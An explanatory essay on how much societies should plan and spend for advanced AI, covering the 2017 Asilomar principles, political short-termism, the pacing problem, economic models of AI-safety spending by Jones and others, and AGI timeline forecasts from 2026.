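# Planning for advanced AI in proportion to its stakes, and why institutions struggle to plan technology for the long term

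## The 2017 principle and the two questions it raises

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work. Planning for it includes anything governments, companies and researchers do in advance to make its arrival go better, such as safety research, legislation and building expert agencies. This takes money and attention now, while the benefits may come years later or never. At a 2017 conference, AI researchers and other scholars agreed that the effort put into planning should match the size of the change. Soon afterwards, one participant remarked that human institutions do little to encourage that effort.

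### The Asilomar principles

The conference took place in January 2017 at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised it as a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico and invited people from economics, law, ethics and philosophy as well as from AI. The result was the institute's list of 23 short statements, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). In number 20, the Importance principle, the *Asilomar AI Principles* states that advanced AI might be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", so people should plan for it and manage it "with commensurate care and resources", meaning in proportion to the expected size of the benefits and harms.

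Principle 21, titled "Risks", covers only dangers. Under it, the risks of AI systems, especially catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". An existential risk is the chance of an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began by collecting views on how to manage AI from published reports and looking for overlap. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups debated the drafts, sometimes producing several competing versions of a principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants. California's legislature later endorsed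 all 23 principles in a resolution. According to the resolution's text in AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the signatories included 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people.

The 90% figure describes opinion among invited guests, and the principle was easy to agree to because it does not commit signatories to a sum, date or institution. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, declined to sign. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) accepted that AI will profoundly alter human life. But he objected that the list contained much ambiguity and no duty to tell the public what advanced systems are for and how they work, so people would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret it well.

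The argument was already in public circulation. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), an article for the British newspaper The Independent, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. The comparison assumes that advanced AI is coming and roughly when, which critics of the argument dispute. Hawking and his colleagues also wrote that little serious research dealt with the problem outside a handful of non-profit institutes. After the Puerto Rico meeting, leaders in academia and industry signed an open letter calling for robust and beneficial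 AI, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. The meeting also produced a set of research priorities.

### What commentators said in 2017

Ariel Conn, a writer for the institute, asked AI specialists about the Importance principle for *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn, 2017). Most replied favourably, but they had very different amounts of effort in mind. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought it "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI, in which case "commensurate" effort would have no upper limit. Bart Selman of Cornell wanted scientists to discuss the issue and make a plan, but doubted that everyone on earth needed to worry.

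Kay Firth-Butterfield, who then led the organisation AI-Austin, suggested why people might fail to live up to the principle. People are "not good at long-term planning because our civil systems don't encourage it", she said, and they must develop the ability. She did not say which systems she meant, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview* she described a background in law and international relations, so elections, legislatures and public agencies are a fair guess. She made the claim in a single sentence and gave no evidence, but it can be checked. If civil systems are at fault, some should plan better than others, whereas a fault in human nature would appear to much the same degree in every country and policy field.

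Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, objected that "you could put any society-changing technology in place of advanced AI" and the sentence would still be true. He named the steam engine, the internet, social media and fire, and said that people had failed to plan well for the last three. Walsh had still signed the principles, and he granted that whatever applies to groundbreaking technologies in general applies to AI once one accepts that AI will be groundbreaking. His objection therefore makes the principle less specific to AI without refuting it. It also makes earlier technologies and dangers fair tests of whether societies can plan at all. *Toby Walsh Interview* (Conn, 2017) contains the longer conversation, in which Walsh gave a reason to expect AI to be harder to plan for than steam. Steam engines needed heavy investment and took perhaps 50 years to have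 real impact, whereas computing spreads faster, and society is "always catching up on technology".

Stefano Ermon of Stanford called AI worth careful thought "although it's hard to plan for it". The difficulty he described differs from Firth-Butterfield's, since even a government with perfect incentives would not know what to prepare for. In *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that people a century ago could hardly have imagined the present, and that when prediction is that hard, "it's better to play it safe". He and Firth-Butterfield both expected large changes well before AI was advanced.

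The Risks principle drew sharper criticism a month later, much of it about the meaning of "commensurate". In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether effort should follow the probability of a harm, the size of the damage, or the product of the two. He worried about using the product. His example was a worldwide catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million. Multiplying that by about eight billion people gives 80 expected deaths, few enough for any health ministry to handle. If the calculation also includes all the people who would never be born, the product can grow until it outweighs every other item in a budget. Much of Lin's worry therefore depends on whom the calculation counts.

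Nate Soares, who then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the principle was based on the wrong quantity. He argued that attention should be proportional to its expected usefulness, and that a society should sometimes do more about a smaller risk because it can make no progress on a larger one. Suppose one danger has an expected death toll of 100 and a given sum of money would reduce it by one per cent, while another has an expected death toll of 20 and the same sum would halve it. The money would save one life if spent on the larger danger and ten if spent on the smaller.

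Dan Weld of the University of Washington endorsed the Risks principle but disliked what he saw as its hidden premise, that AI has a significant probability of posing an existential risk. He worried more about narrower systems with too much freedom to act. For example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in forty-five minutes through an automated system far less intelligent than AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that had harmed nobody.

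### The argument in premises

These objections are easier to place once the argument stands in separate steps:

1. Advanced AI could bring very large benefits and very large harms.
2. There is some chance that it will arrive soon enough for present plans to matter.
3. Planning done beforehand can change the outcome.
4. Therefore societies should put effort into planning in proportion to what is at stake.

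Weld questions how large and how likely the harm is, and Ermon questions whether planning can work. Soares argues that the conclusion has to include the third premise. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a catastrophe when society spends *x* dollars on preventing it, and let *L* be the loss it would cause, in dollars. The expected impact is *p*(*x*) × *L*. On Soares's reading, the next dollar is worth spending as long as it lowers that product by more than a dollar. If no amount of spending changes *p*, society should spend nothing, however large *L* is.

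Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps. Nobody can measure the stakes of an event that has not happened, so economic models take the loss and its probability as inputs and calculate the spending that would follow. Forecasts and measurements of AI progress bear on when advanced AI will arrive, and decision analysis addresses what to prepare when forecasters disagree. The best evidence on whether planning can change outcomes is historical. It covers what people did about dangers they had foreseen and what became of the public bodies that governments set up to look ahead. Budgets show how much effort societies make, and one can compare that effort with the conclusion. Surveys, experiments and statistical studies of elections and lobbying don't address any of the four steps, but they help explain why governments act as they do. The record of AI governance since 2017 bears on both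 government behavior and whether planning for AI works.

The premise about AI's arrival has changed most since the conference. In 2017 Guruduth Banavar of IBM, who supported the Importance principle, told Conn that autonomous AI was "too far out". By December 2026 the strongest models working as agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but methods for aligning and monitoring it remain imperfect.

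How much planning advanced AI warrants is a separate question from why institutions plan too little. In the remark, Firth-Butterfield answers the second question and assumes that institutions do plan too little. A small budget does not prove that they do. A government may spend little because its ministers care only about the next election, or because they have considered the matter and think that advanced AI is remote or that spending now would achieve nothing. It may also spend little because most of the benefit would go to other countries, a cooperation problem that would persist among endlessly patient governments. Even a thoroughly short-sighted government could spend about the right amount if that amount happened to be small.

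### Policy investment, political short-termism and the pacing problem

The principle would require a government to make what political scientists call a policy investment, a policy that imposes costs now to gain larger benefits later. Alan Jacobs proposed the term in a conference paper, *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing* (2004), after complaining that his discipline studied who gets what and how but had come to neglect when. Under his original definition, the policy must reduce what members of a society can consume in the short term, through taxes, rules or spending from the budget. It must also build up the resources it extracts and dedicate them, legally or physically, to a specific future purpose. A pension fund qualifies, and so does a forest that loggers must replant and leave to mature.

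Jacobs defined a policy investment by how the policy is meant to work because its results are not a usable basis for classifying it. Experts disagree about long-term effects, which often have not occurred when someone studies the decision, and by the time they do occur, much else has changed. A policy can therefore fail and still count as an investment. Spending on AI safety research fits the strict definition fairly well because it builds up knowledge and trained people. A rule that only delays a risky product builds up nothing, so it fits only the looser sense that later writers generally use.

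Jacobs also had figures that count against a blanket reading of Firth-Butterfield's remark. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, Belgium's public debt rose from 50 to 120 percent of national product while Britain's fell from about 75 to below 30, and economic forces explain only part of the difference. In the late 1990s, South Korea harvested less than a tenth of its annual forest growth, while Belgium and Finland harvested almost three-quarters. All these governments faced regular elections, so elections alone cannot explain the differences. However, debt and timber are much better understood than advanced AI, and Jacobs regarded uncertainty about consequences as the central difficulty of long-term policy. In his later book, *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), he names three hurdles that a policy investment must clear: the risk of losing votes, the difficulty of predicting effects, and interest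 groups that would rather take gains from others than accept losses now for future benefits. Jacobs called public policy "a struggle over who gets what and a struggle over when", in a passage that Jonathan Boston quoted in a lecture on the subject.

Political short-termism, a preference for policies with quick net benefits over policies with larger but later ones, stands in the way of long-term planning. The term "short-termism" entered British usage as a complaint about the City of London, whose dealings pushed companies to aim for quick profits and high dividends. The political idea goes back in part to the economist William Nordhaus's 1975 work on governments that cut unemployment before an election and left the inflation for afterwards. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed the research and listed the commonly proposed causes as electoral cycles, voters'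 preferences, interest groups and the absence of future people from present decisions. It noted that some of these explanations were offered without substantive evidence.

The earliest work Ogami cites for the full phrase is Garrì's *Political short-termism* (2010), which presents a two-period model with a politician who wants re-election and rational voters. Garrì defines short-termism as a politician providing a public good with immediate benefits when one with only later benefits would be best for society. In the model, a politician can have reason to do this even when voters are rational. This definition is stricter than the everyday one because it requires a judgement about what would be best. By that standard, nobody can show that a government is being short-termist about AI without first working out how much planning AI warrants.

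The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the laws and agencies meant to govern it. The phrase spread through the "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University, which Braden Allenby, Joseph Herkert and Gary Marchant conceived and directed. The project led to the essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In the introduction, Andrew Askland gave the example of privacy law, where legislators write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes until the wording no longer fits. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. The writer Larry Downes had expressed the same idea in 2009 as a "Law of Disruption", under which technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

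Some innovation advocates welcome the lag as a "pacing benefit" because it keeps outdated rules from holding back useful inventions. Adam Thierer saw merit in this view in an article for The Bridge (2018). His best example is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. While the lawsuit dragged on, rival web browsers appeared and made much of it moot. Thierer still wanted some oversight of technologies with serious potential harms, and preferred quick, informal tools such as industry standards and agency guidance. Delay did little damage in the Microsoft case because a market could correct the fault later, so the case is a poor guide to harms that nobody could reverse.

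Slowness and short-sightedness can occur separately. A legislature whose members care about the year 2050 may still need five years to pass a law, and a government that thinks only of the next election can move fast when voters are frightened. Longer terms of office might reduce short-sightedness, but they wouldn't help an agency whose rules take longer to write than the technology takes to change.

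## Economic models of how much to spend

Soares's rule is that the next dollar is worth spending only if it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. Turning this rule into a budget requires estimates of the loss, its probability and the effect of spending. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, made such estimates for a 2025 conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In the main case of Jones's model, a country should spend about 16% of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year on reducing the existential risk from AI, which would be more than $4 trillion for the United States. Much of the result depends on what Jones assumed the money would achieve, and part of it on how the model counts years.

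### The price of a small risk of death

The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain that officials estimate this value by finding out how much a representative group of people would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by a small amount, often one in 10,000. Some analysts ask people directly, while others infer the answer from what people pay for smoke alarms or from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for a reduction of one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

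Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, valued a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. The $100,000 pays for protection over the rest of a person's life, so Jones spread it over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive and got roughly 5–10% of income a year.

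Jones also compared AI with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of the people at risk, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity, to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. The comparison makes the sums look less outlandish, but as Jones conceded, the pandemic was short and few people would say that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow implied that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a 0.44% death rate. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, added that Covid-19 caused deaths people could count and the cost of fighting it was clear, whereas the danger from AI and the remedy are both more speculative.

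### Jones's model

One person stands for the whole population. This person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and mitigation spending *x*, which is money spent to make a catastrophe less likely or less harmful. At the end of a first period, about ten years long, a single existential risk either comes true or passes for good. Its probability is *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If the danger passes, the person goes on to enjoy a remaining life with a discounted value of *V*. The best choice of *x* maximises

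u(*c*) + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here u(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, that consumption brings. Moving a dollar from consumption to mitigation lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best division the two changes cancel out, which gives what economists call the first-order condition:

u′(*c*) = −*p*′(*x*) × *V*.

The left side is the utility lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. This is Soares's rule with the loss measured in utility.

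Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by u′(*c*) × *c* turns the condition into a product of three factors. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to mitigation, then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent. Jones thought that a value of at least 0.01 was plausible, so that one per cent more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the risk itself Jones took 1% over two decades. The value of life is a ratio to yearly consumption: $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's consumption in 2023, is about 180. The rough answer is therefore

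0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

For a share this small, *s* / (1 − *s*) is almost the same as *s*, so the result is about 1.8% of GDP. Only the last of the three inputs comes from data. If effectiveness were ten times higher and the risk ten times lower, the result would still be 1.8%.

### Solving the baseline case

The rough calculation holds effectiveness fixed, although it must change with the amount spent. For a full solution, Jones gave the risk a definite shape. Without mitigation it is 1%. No amount of money can remove half of it. The other half shrinks exponentially: a sum equal to one year's GDP, spread over the ten-year window, would halve it, and a second such sum would halve what was left. If society spends a share *s* of GDP in each of the ten years, the risk is

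*p* = 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93*s*).

At *s* = 10%, ten years of spending add up to one year's GDP, and e^(−0.693) is one half, as it should be.

The value of life also needs adjusting. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so 180 years' worth of consumption becomes 135, and discounting at 1% a year brings it down to about 122. Removing the whole removable half of the risk is then worth 0.5% × 122, or roughly 0.6 of a year's GDP. (The model treats consumption and GDP as the same thing.)

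Jones first solved this by hand, with three simplifications. They replace the exponential curve with a straight line, round 6.93 down to 5, and assume that giving up a dollar hurts equally whether people are giving up a little or a lot. The condition becomes 1 + 5*s* = 5 × 0.6, so

*s* ≈ 0.6 − 0.2 = 40% of GDP.

Jones pointed out that the simplifications behind this estimate don't hold for a share this large. In the model, the first dollar of mitigation buys $4.23 of benefit (6.93 × 0.61). Further dollars buy less because the easiest reductions come first, so the benefit per dollar shrinks to 4.23 × e^(−6.93*s*). The sacrifice per dollar grows to 1 / (1 − *s*)², since people who have less to consume miss each further dollar more. At 40% of GDP, the last dollar would buy 26 cents of benefit at a sacrifice of $2.78. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP, where benefit and sacrifice are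 equal at about $1.41. Diminishing returns alone would bring the answer down to about 21%, so they account for most of the difference from the simplified estimate. Spending 15.8% removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

The results below, all from Jones, change one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
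| Risk of 0.5% without mitigation | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% without mitigation | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP cuts the removable risk by 20% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP cuts the removable risk by 80% | 12.5 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

The optimal amount to spend on mitigation falls when mitigation is much less effective than in the baseline, because the money achieves little, and also when it is much more effective, because less money is needed.

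### When the best sum is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's approximation this happens if

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates) × (years in the period) × (value of eliminating all of it) < 1.

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, eliminating that tenth would be worth 0.12 of a year's GDP, and the product would be 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6. The first dollar would buy about 60 cents of benefit (85 cents on the exact curve) and every later dollar less, so society should spend nothing. Society should also spend nothing if the baseline risk is 0.1%.

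The ten in that condition is questionable because the model values life in years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period, so it treats a sacrifice lasting ten years as though it lasted one. By the model's own valuation, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the programme costs almost four times what it is worth. A calculation by hand also puts the cost above the benefit. In slides from August 2025, Jones described the baseline as one in which spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person.

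With cost and benefit in the same units, the first dollar buys about 42 cents of benefit in the baseline case, so the best amount to spend is zero. Large spending can still be justified, but only at a higher risk. The equation depends only on the product of the risk and the value of life, so multiplying each risk by ten corrects the results. Spending then becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and the best amount reaches 8.3% of GDP a year at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at a risk of 10%. The rough calculation also falls, to 1.8% of a single year's GDP, or about 0.18% a year for a decade, which is still about $54 billion a year in the United States.

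Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The risk varied evenly between 0 and 2%, the removable share between 0 and 100%, and the effect of a year's GDP on the removable risk between 0 and 99%. In the January 2025 draft, the best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. Fewer than one run in fifty fell between zero and 1%, so the best choice was nearly always either to spend nothing or to fund a very large programme. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7% and reduced the zero cases to 12.8%. These runs use the accounting just described, so consistent units would lower the averages and make zero more common.

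The numbers barely changed before publication, but Jones's claims became more cautious. The March draft and the August slides have the same simulation results as the January draft. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give a baseline of around 16% in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the book in which the chapter appeared. In the January abstract, Jones called it "optimal" to invest at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones wrote that such spending "can be justified". At the end of the August slides, Jones thought it straightforward to justify a much smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year.

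### Cost-benefit analysis without distant generations

All these results, except the last row of the table, count only people now alive. The best-known argument for spending heavily on existential risk also counts all the people who would never be born. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often make this argument. Shulman and Thornley thought that a democratic government could not act on it, because most voters would refuse the extreme burdens it would justify placing on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it would justify cutting medical care to fund sealed colonies where residents trained to rebuild civilisation.

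They argued that governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending than today's. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and took their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these figures, an American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

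Next they listed things the US government could do, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assumed that the whole package would lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package would save about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
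- At $7 million a life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years and analysts discount it at 7% a year, the highest official rate, it is worth $646 billion today.

Under Shulman and Thornley's deliberately unfavourable assumptions, the benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. Their best estimate of the reduction was 0.5 points. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost with that estimate, the department's main value of life and a 3% discount rate.

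This supports a more modest conclusion about AI than Jones's model does. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, or $1 billion a year, and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. A package can also pass the test as a whole even if one item fails. However, on the same unfavourable assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by only about one part in 65,000. The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is also a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defended it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit present evidence, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

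They calculated that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people already alive in 2025. If they are right, neglecting these dangers mainly harms people who are already alive, and future people's lack of a vote, one of the usual explanations of political short-termism, would explain little of the shortfall in spending. Elections could still explain it, since the politicians who approved the money would face the voters again before most of the benefit arrived.

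### Risk, growth and other catastrophes

Jones took the arrival of advanced AI as given and asked what to spend on safety. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also asked whether a benevolent planner would want the technology at all. "P(doom)" usually means the probability of human extinction this century. They studied transformative AI, which they defined as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, a narrower category than advanced AI. In their model, the planner would pay a great deal to lower even a small risk of extinction. If no effort could bring the risk to zero, the planner might prefer to do without the technology.

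That preference depends on whether there is an upper limit to the utility people can get from wealth. If there is, no amount of economic growth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything. Otherwise, a sufficiently rich future can outweigh the risk. Jones illustrated the difference with results from an earlier paper, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, which rises without limit, people should accept a risk of 33%. With more realistic aversion to risk, the figure drops to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates, because people then weigh one cause of death against another. Growiec and Prettner found that their planner would spend heavily on safety even when utility has no limit, so their case for mitigation spending depends less on that assumption than their case for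 forgoing the technology.

They concluded that the world invests alarmingly little in AI safety. However, the amount a planner would pay to eliminate a risk is only an upper limit on sensible spending, because under Soares's rule the right amount also depends on what the money achieves. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different doubt, arguing that work of this kind takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, would harm people. Someone who shares this doubt can use a lower probability of catastrophe in these models.

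These calculations become harder when a society faces several catastrophes at once. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that such dangers cannot be assessed separately, because averting all of them may be a mistake even if the benefit of averting each one alone exceeds its cost. Large programmes make people poorer, so each further dollar is harder to give up. In Jones's model, a society that already gives up 15.8% of GDP for AI safety feels the loss of each further dollar 1.41 times as much as before. A pandemic programme that returned $1.20 on the dollar would therefore be worth funding only if it came before the AI programme. However, dealing with pandemics also raises the benefit of AI safety, because people then have more years of life to lose to AI. Jones noted that other dangers can enter the model through the discount rate, and expected small ones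 to change the results little.

This matters more for larger programmes. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost just over 0.1% of American GDP a year, too little to change the value of a dollar to anyone. Jones's baseline would cost more than a hundred times as much, and at that scale a government would have to consider AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change together.

### The inputs under strain

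The most important unknown is how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. No experiment or historical record supports the assumption that spending a year's GDP would halve the removable risk. Varying that reduction evenly between 0 and 99% doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because the average run is still about as optimistic as the baseline. The exponential curve is also an assumption. It makes the first dollar the most productive and rules out spending that increases risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) considered that a real possibility, since many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

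It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari asked whether one can separate investment in safety from the pace of AI development, since most measures experts propose affect both. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference, thought the only known way to deal with the risk was to slow AI down dramatically. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans added that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If slowing AI is the main remedy, people forgo growth and medical progress to reduce the risk, and a research budget is the wrong measure of effort.

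*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the trade-off in computing power instead of dollars. In its starting case, a laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and a regulator decides whether to take more for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but delays the benefits of AI. In one calculation, customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. With most of the extra safety work done early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. The model is more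 specific than Jones's curve about how safety work reduces risk and who gives up resources for it. But its numbers are no firmer, and Gan describes them as a scenario built from risk judgements, not as estimated probabilities.

Expert estimates of the risk are uncertain for similar reasons. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and the averages were above 10%. Lashkari listed biases that could distort such answers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how a question is framed, and quoted critics who thought the survey itself was slanted towards catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley acknowledged that researchers' answers in an earlier survey had shifted implausibly with minor changes of wording. The usual reply is that the conclusion holds even if the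 risk is much lower, which is why Jones chose 1%. This reply is weaker when the units are consistent, because the baseline case then supports large spending at the survey's medians but not at 1%. The difference between 1% and 5% therefore matters a great deal, and surveys are a poor way to settle it.

Lashkari suggested another way to handle uncertain probabilities: choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible estimate. Someone who follows this rule spends more as the experts' disagreement widens to include higher estimates of the risk. Others see the same disagreement as a reason to wait for better information.

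How to value the loss from extinction is also uncertain. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's chapter, Chevalier (2025) accepted that society should invest significantly but questioned whether the loss of everyone should be valued as the sum of individual losses. Governments derive the value of a statistical life from small risks to some people, such as the risks of driving. Their spending on asteroid defence implies a far lower value, about $0.75 million a life. The gap may mean that people care less about extinction than the sum implies, or that governments neglect it. Adding up individual lives may also understate the loss, because it leaves out later generations. In Jones's calculations, including one future generation the size of the present population nearly doubles the optimal spending.

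Chevalier also observed that someone who stays at home in a pandemic gets much of the benefit, while a country that makes AI safer also protects every other country. Shulman and Thornley's calculation partly answers this point, because it counts only American lives and the package's benefits still exceed its costs. The United States would therefore gain by paying for the package alone, but if each country counted only its own citizens, the world would still spend too little.

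Even a well-justified budget might be impossible to spend well at short notice. The forum commenter feared that $100 billion a year, arriving suddenly, would leave the world worse off than no money. Jones's model leaves out this problem by assuming that a dollar buys as much safety in the first year as in the tenth. Increasing spending gradually would avoid some of the waste, but delay is harmful if the danger is close. In Gan's model, much of the safety work should be done early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. Shulman and Thornley partly avoid the problem by starting from a list of projects with estimated costs.

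The effect of spending is the least certain input, so these models are more informative when used to calculate how large an effect would justify a given budget. Jones's $100 billion a year for ten years comes to $1 trillion. With 340 million Americans and Jones's value for the life they would have left after a decade, that sum would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,300. Economics cannot establish whether a research programme would achieve that reduction, because that depends on whether safety methods work on systems that nobody has built yet.

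## Deciding what to prepare while forecasts disagree

In Jones's model, the danger from AI arrives after ten years, and the best budget falls by about a third if it arrives after twenty. Governments don't know when it will arrive, and forecasts made in 2026 for advanced AI range from 2028 to the second half of the century. Planners can use decision analysis, the study of how to choose when the results depend on facts nobody knows yet, to identify preparations that make sense under almost all of these forecasts and disagreements that would change a decision, though it cannot settle which forecast is right.

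### Forecasts in 2026

Most forecasters give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close to advanced AI that each defines differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a strict definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters'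 median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

People at the leading laboratories expect large changes much sooner. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, whereas the panel's standard concerns jobs and prices. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, considered a narrower milestone, the automation of AI research, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They judged that AI systems are on track to do most of this research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

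The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest method, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), extrapolates the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated this factor at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about spring 2028. If the current factor is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the amount above 1 must grow from 0.04 to 19, which would take 44 months. The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically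 feasible, with no government slowing it down.

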